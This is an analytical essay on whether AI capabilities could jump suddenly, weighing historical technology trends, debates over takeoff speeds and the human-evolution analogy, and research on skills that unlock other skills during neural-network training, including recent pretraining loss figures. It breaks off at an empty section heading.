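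Although printing came from a cascade of advances, it did not produce a clear jump in the number of books. AI Impacts found that the number had been doubling every 104 years and then began doubling every 43 years. The cascade also didn't give the first printing firm a lasting lead. By 1490 the centre of the trade was Venice, which produced about a seventh of all the editions printed in Europe that century.

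### Many small insights or a few large ones

Hanson expected chains of innovation to produce a faster rate of progress, shared among many competitors. He opened his exchange with Yudkowsky, which they later published, by imagining a company called UberTool whose tools can be used to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the cycle until it can enter and dominate almost any industry. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools often help to improve other tools, but that the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

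The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. The team had the right idea long before almost everyone else and used its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

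Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many minor ones. It tends to be smaller if competitors can find out what the others are doing, or if they buy from one another, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread their benefits more widely than earlier transitions mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the outcome he doubted, a cascade inside a single project in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI software that quickly leads it to several related ones.

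He has taken a similar view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he suggests that insects' intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but thought it left out what mattered most. He added differences in how competitors are built and how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He thought these factors, together with the advantage of past success, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also thought competitors would share less if they had different values and believed they were racing for a single great prize. Engelbart, by contrast, had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky argued that a programmer with a real insight into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage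 over those without it.

Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would gain more from past success than human teams with good tools would. Engelbart's team is only one case, so its failure can hardly settle the question. It shows that a loop of improving tools isn't enough, but it is little evidence about a much faster loop.

Leaks limit how many months ahead a leader can be, but how much better its technology is also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose rivals can copy everything the leader does after six months. If the technology improves by 10% a year, the leader is only about 5% ahead. If it doubles every month, the same delay puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64. Nuclear weapons show that the stakes can be large even when the delay is short, since the United States had them to itself for only four years, and spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. Hanson is probably right that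 most advances spread, but this prevents a dangerous lead only if they spread quickly compared with the rate of progress.

### Tweaks and leaps in programming contests

Hanson's claim about small insights is easier to test than his claim about leaks. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, examined 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Each lasted a week and drew about 120 participants on average, who submitted 47,967 entries in all. The problems were too hard to solve exactly in the time, so there was always room for a better program. Once the organisers had scored an entry, anyone could see its code and copy it. (In the later contests this applied only from the third day, and the researchers left out the first two.)

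Miu and colleagues studied programming contests in which the best entry scored, on average, 40 times better than the first. They compared each entry with the leader, line by line. They called a small change to the leader a tweak and an entry that had little in common with it a leap. People submitted two or three tweaks for every leap. Only about 6% of all entries took the lead, and among those, tweaks outnumbered leaps 16 to 1.

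Leaps mattered more than that ratio suggests. Most leaps failed, often badly, but the average successful one improved the score by 0.0033 on a scale that allows comparison between contests. The average successful tweak improved it by 0.0003. Sixteen tweaks therefore added up to 0.0048, so leaps supplied roughly 40% of the progress. The estimate is rough because individual gains varied widely, but it suggests that the few leaps and the many tweaks mattered about equally.

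Even the leaps relied on other people's work. On average, a successful leap contained code that originated in 36 earlier entries, and a successful tweak contained code from 64. Participants usually copied from only two or three recent entries, but those entries had copied from others. This supports Hanson's view that good tools draw on a large community.

The contests can't show how quickly rivals would learn of an advance its inventor wanted to hide, because the rules made everyone publish. They also had a fixed goal, so nobody could win by finding a new use for a program, and the kind of cascade Lane describes could not happen. Miu and colleagues think the fixed goal may be why the entries became more alike over time, while human technology as a whole has become more varied.

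### Bursts in electronic components

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) looked for bursts of progress in products on sale. They collected about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues and closely studied 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they found the level that only the best 1% of products reached. If this level beat the previous record by more than about 26%, they counted the year as an advance. They grouped advances in consecutive years into one episode.

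Of the 63 episodes, 49 lasted a single observed year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with the 33% that steady growth would give.

These figures make it unlikely that the capabilities grew steadily, but they are weaker evidence for any particular kind of burst. Each window starts with an advance by design, so the first year always shows a substantial gain. And if advances are rare, most will stand alone by chance. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, 11% of yearly observations (270 of 2,449) were advances. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year, more than the 78% in the smaller sample. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that a proper test would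 compare the data with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

The researchers chose the 29 capabilities by hand, so the result may not apply to other components, let alone to technology in general. The yearly data are also too coarse to reveal most cascades, because ten linked advances within one year would look the same as a single leap. Some years have too few products to use, so a gain spread over those years looks sudden.

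The next advance was hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong trained a statistical model on the past record of each capability, and its forecasts got worse when they added twenty further facts about the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers.

### Why valuable jumps may be rarer

Most of the discontinuities AI Impacts found were in features that are good to have but aren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired a small shell, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

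*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, gives a reason to expect fewer jumps in the things people care about most. Suppose that guns can fire a bullet at 100 metres per second, and that a gun would be a hundred times more useful if it could fire one at just over 500. Manufacturers could charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so they would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make it. If an ordinary gun is worth $100, the first fast one might cost nearly $10,000. Its speed would be five times the old record, but buyers would get little more for each dollar than before, because the effort to reach that speed would have used up most of the gain.

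Nuclear weapons fit this argument, since their jump in explosive power did not clearly reduce costs. But the argument assumes that people can foresee a valuable advance and reach it sooner with more effort. Neither assumption held for the ceramic superconductors, because hardly anyone expected them to exist.

It also works best when every copy is expensive. If most of the $10,000 went into designing the first fast gun, later copies might cost little more than ordinary guns. Once rivals had copied the design and brought the price down, buyers would get a hundred times the value for about the same money. The jump in value would then follow the jump in speed, with a delay that depended on how quickly the design spread.

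The evidence on value is thin because AI Impacts had few trends that measured it, and some of those, such as the price of medieval books, rest on poor data. The component catalogues also give a reason not to assume that a record in technical performance is a record in economic value. For a typical capability, only about 1.5% of the products listed came within 25% of the record. The catalogues don't include sales figures, but manufacturers evidently saw a market for many components that were far from the best.

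## The argument from human evolution to sudden jumps in AI

People who expect sudden jumps in AI often point to human evolution. If a cascade is the explanation for the human case, the argument needs five premises, though its supporters rarely write them all out:

1. Humans far exceed chimpanzees in abilities that matter for AI, such as science and engineering.
2. They gained those abilities quickly by evolutionary standards.
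3. Selection pressure was roughly steady, so a chain of enabling links explains the speed.
4. AI developers are searching among designs that contain similar chains.
5. Developers won't find and use the early links long before the late ones.

If all five are true, AI might make modest progress for years and then improve enormously in a short time. If any is false, human evolution gives much less reason to expect such a jump, though there could be other reasons.

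### Clever individuals or shared knowledge

Humans can build nuclear power stations and chimpanzees can't, but no human could build one alone. Much simpler ways of life also depend on knowledge that nobody could work out in one lifetime. *The cultural evolution of technology* gives the example of the Central Inuit, who built snow houses and heated them to about 10 °C with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They harpooned seals at breathing holes in winter and from kayaks in open water. A manual for all their technology would take hundreds of pages.

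AI Impacts therefore asks whether humans succeeded because their individual minds were much better or because language let groups share innovations. A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. Children aged about two and a half did roughly as well as chimpanzees on tests of how the physical world works, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone. Adult humans might still outperform adult chimpanzees on the physical tests, since human abilities take much longer to develop.

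An individual human brain must still differ from a chimpanzee's in some important way, because a chimpanzee brought up in a human home hears the same conversations as a child but never learns to hold one. This gives humans a large advantage, but much of it may be the ability to learn from others and add to what they know. If so, it is more important to watch for AI that can absorb and extend shared knowledge than for AI that can solve problems from scratch.

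### Converting evolutionary time into research time

Two million years of brain growth and 10,000 years of farming are both short compared with the whole history of brains. But drawing any conclusion about AI from this requires converting evolutionary time into research time, and the result depends almost entirely on when one starts counting.

AI has been a named field of research since 1956, or for 70 years. If those 70 years correspond to the 600 million years that brains have existed, two million years correspond to about 12 weeks, and the time since the first farms to about ten hours. If the 70 years correspond instead to the six million years or so since the split from chimpanzees, two million years correspond to 23 years.

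Yudkowsky made a conversion of this kind in 2021, in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He suggested that an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month before one that was great at it. Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison, because culture must have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture was already thousands of times faster. Likewise, he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and to take something like a year at that point to double its impact. His argument seems sensible if AI doesn't leap straight past human speed, which is the point in dispute.

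### Did natural selection change its target?

The best-known objection is that natural selection was not selecting for the things humans are good at. Christiano (2018) makes it in *Takeoff speeds*, which is about the "takeoff" of AI, its rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Chimpanzees live by skills that have little to do with science or with building up knowledge. An individual barely gains from teaching the next generation, and selection can't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture may always have been possible, but for a long time they brought too little benefit to spread.

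Suppose farmers breed cattle for a century by keeping the fattest, then switch to keeping those that give the most milk. Milk yields stay flat until the switch and then climb, because the farmers have changed what they select for. Someone who saw only the milk records might suspect a breakthrough in breeding instead.

AI developers want useful systems from the start and will keep wanting them. Christiano therefore concluded that "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear". The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this the changing selection pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that if somebody had selected apes for human-like success all along, there would probably have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that did human things somewhat less well.

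*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* replies that evolution is still evidence about the range of possible designs. Natural selection moves in small steps, so if ability rose abruptly, there must be "cliffs", places where a small change in design makes a big difference in ability. Developers may be more likely to find them than natural selection was, because they deliberately aim for ability.

Examined closely, the human record doesn't show a sudden jump. Roughly 200,000 generations have passed since the split from chimpanzees, and brains grew by a tiny amount in each. Fast but gradual progress would fit that record just as well. One reader of the essay concluded that selection for intelligence started late and then made fairly fast progress, which is little evidence about AI either way. The essay claims only "small but positive evidence" for sudden change.

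Ngo asked why no other animal has advanced cultural skills, and gave very rough odds to three answers. The first, at 45%, was Christiano's explanation that selection never favoured such skills directly. Language is useless without a listener, and speakers can lie. But chimpanzees help one another in other ways, perhaps because helping began among relatives, and Ngo thought language could have started the same way. The second answer, at 40%, was that cultural skills are of little use until an animal has good enough memory and social skills to copy others accurately. The third, at 15%, was that cultural skills are too complex to evolve before those other abilities. The last two total 55%, so Ngo thought it slightly more likely than not that the obstacle was one AI developers could also run into.

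A change in what selection favours can itself be part of a cascade. In the simulations of brains and culture, selection began to favour good copiers because earlier learning had produced something worth copying. AI developers can skip enabling links like this one, which only make the next advance more worthwhile. Apes may have needed politics before wit became valuable to them, but a company that wants a witty AI can start work on one today. Developers can't skip a link in which one ability makes another possible. If a mind has to nest thoughts before it can nest sentences, demand for language won't remove that step. Christiano's objection therefore applies only to the first kind of link, and nobody knows which kind mattered more in human evolution.

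### Do AI designs contain similar chains?

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that natural selection had not optimized for general ability, but he still thought the result was informative. Selection had shaped human brains for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could also design a nuclear power station. He argued that because selection adds only a few genes at a time, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must extend its abilities to a huge range of new subjects.

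The size of the change is debatable, because a substantial part of the two genomes doesn't line up, though much of that DNA probably has little effect on the brain. A bigger problem is that a brain has to fit inside a skull and grow from a limited set of genes, while a neural network can be far larger and can learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yudkowsky granted that this offered another route to some abilities. He was thinking of systems like GPT-3, a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of human text) from the AI company OpenAI. He considered its skills broad but shallow, and thought that a deeper kind of generality had yet to be found.

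Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended a stronger version of this view in 2025. He thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, uses a fairly simple learning method that language models lack. His evidence is that the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond humans in nearly every field. But once somebody gets the brain's method to do anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow within about two years, with perhaps 30 person-years of research at most. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system.

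If Byrnes is right, there will be a sudden jump, caused mainly by one large insight and an overhang of computer chips that people had already built for something else, rather than by a cascade. AI Impacts is sceptical of arguments like this because people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare.

Byrnes also expected language models to remain everyday research tools, in the same category as search engines, a prediction that has held up poorly. He chose the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of how long a problem can stay unsolved despite fame and a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's language model, Claude. A computer checked every step in the proof language Lean, and the Lean community certified the result in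 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There may still be a simpler and better method to discover, but it is now harder to argue that AI can't get much further without one.

### Would developers find the early links first?

Christiano argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse AGI would already transform the world. AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to brain size. If making a system larger is a cheap way to make it much better, developers will not wait until the end to do it, so they should already be using huge amounts of hardware by the time their systems approach human level.

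People can also fill in for whatever an AI can't do. A program that writes good code but misunderstands customers is still worth buying, because an employee can talk to the customers. But an animal that reasons well and can't find food will die. Ngo, who otherwise criticizes Christiano's argument, considers this a natural reason to expect the economic value of AI to grow fairly continuously.

But Ngo doubts that developers will notice every important opportunity. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, which now dominate the field, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple versions. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating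 culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to AI.

If Christiano needs both claims and they are independent, his argument has only a 15% chance of working. Ngo did not draw so strong a conclusion, and said that writing the essay had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The 30% claim is also stricter than Christiano needs, because developers can miss many simple changes and still make fairly smooth progress, as long as none of them matters too much on its own.

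An overlooked idea might matter more the longer it goes unnoticed, because computing power keeps growing. Ngo distinguishes ideas that replace computing power from ideas that make better use of it. A hand-written rule that saves a fixed amount of calculation becomes less important as computers get faster. An idea that makes every calculation ten times as productive adds more in absolute terms on a bigger computer, but on an exponential trend a tenfold gain equals the same number of years of progress whenever it arrives. A delay makes the jump larger only if the multiplier grows with computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example of a multiplier that grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that its advantage over an older design increased as models got larger.

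Developers may also be optimizing for the wrong thing. They usually train systems on what they can measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out that AI researchers have mostly relied on narrow stand-ins for intelligence. An ability that nobody is measuring could then rise abruptly while the measured ones improve smoothly, for the same reason that milk yields could jump on a farm that had bred only for meat. Christiano's explanation of the human case can therefore be used as an argument against his forecast for AI.

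So far, language models have mostly developed as Christiano expected. Companies sold weak versions for years before they had strong ones, and customers found uses for the weak versions despite obvious gaps. This doesn't rule out an overlooked idea somewhere else. Byrnes lists wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin among inventions that people could have made many years earlier, though he concedes that such cases are rare when the possible profits are enormous.

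### Inheriting a culture or building one

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump came from overcoming a problem that AI doesn't have. (The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas.) What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Its genes pass to the next generation, but they change only slightly each time. Humans began to pass on what they learned through culture as well, which allowed learning to build up. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes the same comparison and concludes that the jump happened "for evolution-specific reasons".

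The contrast is real, though a little too sharp, since chimpanzees do learn some skills from one another. Early apes had little to copy, so being good at copying brought them little benefit. But people had already written an enormous amount for language models to learn from, so each improvement in a model's ability to use this text brings some benefit straight away. There is therefore no obvious reason for progress to stall and then take off.

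Language models may therefore have skipped the step that mattered most in human evolution. They have inherited human culture but do not necessarily have a culture of their own. A model's discoveries in one conversation are usually lost afterwards unless somebody saves them, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. AI systems would be developing their own culture if they routinely kept their discoveries, passed them on and built on them.

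How much knowledge AI systems could accumulate would depend, as it does for humans, on how little each generation loses. Computers copy files almost perfectly, but if a thousand systems leave a million notes, a useful discovery is effectively lost unless someone or something can tell it from the errors. Once most losses had been eliminated, a small improvement in checking could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge accumulates.

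Christiano's objection works well here, though, because developers already want AI systems that remember and share what they learn. Shared files, code libraries and training new models on the output of old ones already do this in part. Building up shared knowledge still seems to me the part of the human story that AI is most likely to repeat, but the benefits could arrive gradually as these methods improve.

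Byrnes doubts that language models could create a culture without a human one to imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language, whereas a language model that had never seen grammatical language would not start producing it. But other kinds of AI can take at least a first step towards culture without imitating people. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put simple AI agents in a virtual world where they had to cooperate, with no human language to learn from. The agents invented signals with recognisable meanings and combined them into short messages, though this is still far from cumulative culture.

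### The 2021 exchange, five years later

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Both tended to extrapolate existing trends for the near future and disagreed mainly about what would happen later. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Neither doubling has happened yet, so their main disagreement is still unresolved.

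They also discussed Codex, OpenAI's newly released system for writing code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it nearly useless and predicted, roughly correctly, that coding assistants would gradually improve and speed up programming a good deal before any takeoff.

Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. He and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano first said less than 4%, though he became less confident after looking at past problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. On those first figures, the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about four to one.

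The gold-medal result is weaker evidence of sudden jumps. Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, one point short of gold. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it did not skip the stages in between, which is consistent with his view that progress is gradual.

### What one case can support

Yudkowsky has acknowledged that human intelligence gives him a sample of one. That one case is enough to prove that natural selection, which doesn't look ahead, can produce minds able to invent science. But it can't show how often a search for intelligence ends in a sudden jump, and it is especially weak evidence when two explanations fit it about equally well.

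Christiano pointed out that this limits how far the human case should change anyone's mind. Suppose you start by giving a 20% chance to his story that selection changed its target, and that this story would fully explain the human record. The record then had at least a 20% chance of looking as it does even if intelligence isn't prone to jumps, so it can favour the view that intelligence is prone to jumps by at most five to one. If you had given that view a 10% chance, the record could raise it to 36% at most. If you had given Christiano's story an 80% chance, the limit would be 12%. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts we have often don't deserve much confidence in advance. So they disagree mainly about how plausible the change of target was to begin with, which the human case can't settle by itself.

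The argument is also subject to a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have examined. Only a species that evolved high intelligence can ask how it happened, so humans would find that their ancestors had succeeded, however unlikely that was. Octopuses and crows did evolve good memories and problem-solving skills separately from apes, so those abilities can't depend entirely on one lucky accident. But no other species has developed anything like human science, so nobody can check whether a second one would have done so as quickly.

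## Skills that unlock other skills while a model is trained

Researchers can rerun a neural network's training, unlike human evolution, so they can leave something out the second time and see which later skills fail to appear.

Training starts with the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Like natural selection, this method, called gradient descent, is limited by its reliance on small changes that help immediately. If a skill needs several parts and no part helps by itself, gradient descent has little to guide it.

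### A staircase of patterns

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, described a kind of problem on which small steps are enough. Suppose each example is a list of 100 numbers, every one of them +1 or −1 at random, and the network has to predict an answer that depends only on the first three:

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

At the start, only x1 helps predict the answer, which averages 1 when x1 is +1 and −1 when x1 is −1. Neither x2 nor x3 helps on its own, because the answer averages 0 whichever value it takes. Once the network takes x1 into account, x2 starts to matter. Among the examples with x1 = +1, the answer averages 2 if x2 is +1 and 0 if x2 is −1. After that, x3 accounts for the rest. The average squared error falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, with a flat stretch before each drop.

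Without the lower steps, the answer is only x1x2x3. Knowing x1 and x2 but not x3 doesn't help predict it, since it is still +1 half the time. A person searching by hand would check at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 single numbers to find the three in the staircase, but up to 161,700 sets of three to find them from the product alone.

Gradient descent runs into a similar gap, though it searches differently. Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, rate a problem by its leap, the largest number of new inputs the network must pick up at once if it learns the terms in the best order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the bare product a leap of 3. They conjecture, and prove for a restricted class of problems, that with d inputs the training time grows roughly as d² for leaps of 1 or 2, and as d to the power of the leap for larger ones. With 100 inputs,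 the bare product of three would take about 100 times as long as the staircase. For a product of ten, the factor would be about 10^16. In the 2021 experiments, a standard network learned a ten-step staircase but failed to learn the top step alone.

This is an enabling link in the strict sense, and the test resembles Arthur and Polak's removal of the full adder from their list of needs. Training on a staircase produces several modest drops in error. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022) trained networks on bare products instead. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly, although the weights on the right inputs had been growing slowly during the flat period. So one big, late drop in a training curve isn't a sign of a cascade, since this one happened because the steps were missing.

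In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark (2025) also found that learning simpler skills can unlock harder ones. To produce networks with one narrow skill, they sometimes had to train on a much wider range of tasks, which included the simpler skills that the narrow one depended on. However, they had built that dependence into an artificial task, and it is unknown how much of ordinary text involves skills that build on one another in this way.

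### Grammar and copying

The evidence from language models is messier. These models have attention heads, which let them draw on other words in a text while processing one of them. Angelica Chen and colleagues tracked the training of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). During one brief period, some heads began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the model's error fell steeply. Afterwards, the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

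That order could have been a coincidence, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty during training that discouraged heads from forming these connections. With the penalty in place throughout, the model did not develop its usual grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the link is causal. The test is less clean than deleting a step from the staircase, because the penalty may have disturbed other things the heads were doing. Surprisingly, when the researchers applied the penalty only briefly at the start, the finished model was better than one trained normally. The grammatical connections had been competing with other useful habits, so a structure that enables one skill can hold back others.

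Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler skill in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. If the name "Harriet Blenkinsop" appears early in a story and the model later reaches "Harriet", the head makes "Blenkinsop" more likely. This usually takes two heads in different layers. The first records, at each word, which word came before it. The second uses those records to find the word that followed the current word earlier in the text and copies it, so it is useless without the first.

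Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) of a text than the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this advantage appeared abruptly, at the same time as the induction heads. It did not appear this way in one-layer models, which can't combine heads to form induction heads. When the researchers altered the design so that a single head could use the preceding token, one-layer models showed the abrupt change too, and two-layer models showed it sooner. Switching off induction heads in small trained models also removed much of the advantage. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the advantage and the induction heads appeared at the same time.

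Later work has corrected the broader claim that induction heads explain how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) switched off different heads in 12 language models. They found that learning from examples depended mainly on function vector heads, which represent the task that the examples have in common. This dependence was clearest in larger models. But many function vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the harder one. Switching off heads in a trained model can't show whether the function vector heads depended on that mechanism to form.

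Aaditya Singh and colleagues have intervened during training, though only in small networks. For *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), they held chosen parts of the network fixed while the rest learned, and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. In *Strategy Coopetition* (2025), they found that, in their set-up, the ability to learn from the prompt could not appear quickly without the slow growth of a competing strategy that shared some of its circuits. The competing strategy eventually replaced it.

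### How smooth parts make a sharp whole

A skill can also appear suddenly without another skill unlocking it, even if the model improves steadily at each step of the task. Suppose a task takes ten steps, one mistake ruins the result, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10), which in most tests would look like no ability at all. At 80% per step, the whole task succeeds about 11% of the time, at 95% about 60%, and at 99% about 90%.

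Such a jump is a threshold effect, though it can also start a cascade. If the model learns to notice its own mistakes and gets one retry per step, 80% reliability becomes 96%, and the ten-step task goes from 11% to 66% although the model is no better at any single attempt. A skill of that sort makes a whole range of long tasks worth trying at once. (The figures assume that it spots every mistake and that the second attempt is as good as the first.)

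Much of the dispute over "emergent" abilities is about how tests are scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and collected many examples in which scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring was often responsible. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exactly right answer or the right multiple-choice option. When the researchers instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the same answers showed steady improvement, so the jump must have come from the scoring.

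Wei replied that people often want the exact answer. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. Wei's point is true, but it concerns what users notice rather than how the network learned.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, the average error in predicting text, instead of by their size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The choice of metric can't explain those cases. It also can't explain the sudden changes that Chen and Olsson found, because those appeared in the prediction error itself.

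Luck also explains some sudden jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with network size, but someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on which runs they got.

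### Loss curves from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Until late 2026, outsiders could not check how these ideas applied to the strongest models, because companies kept their loss figures private. OpenAI's chief scientist then published them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of data. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, comes later.

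The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and lower is better. OpenAI measured it on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The figures below, and the abilities that OpenAI's chart attaches to some of them, are in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report.

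| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Ability marked on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Improves by thinking before it answers |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
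| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | |

Small gains in predicting each token compound over a long passage. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%, which makes the exact text of a 100-token passage about six billion times as likely. Predicting a passage is not the same as solving a problem, but a small gain per token could also matter a great deal in long work.

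*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. No single model was a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The largest step since GPT-4, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, was a little under two years ahead of the old trend, and the whole fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra was just under five years ahead. The rate of progress rose instead, which is how a cascade of modest advances would appear in such a record.

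The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, noting that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president described the model of early 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The company may therefore have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power it already had, which would be an overhang. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, which seems right. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki also says in a footnote that most of the acceleration came from long investment in research and computing.

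Part of the bend might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of code, and it also changed how its models split text into tokens around the time of GPT-4o. Ord also worried that newer models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Vladimir Ivanov's analysis of freely downloadable models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, suggests that this matters little, because it got much the same results from code, web pages and other text.

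### Cascade or threshold?

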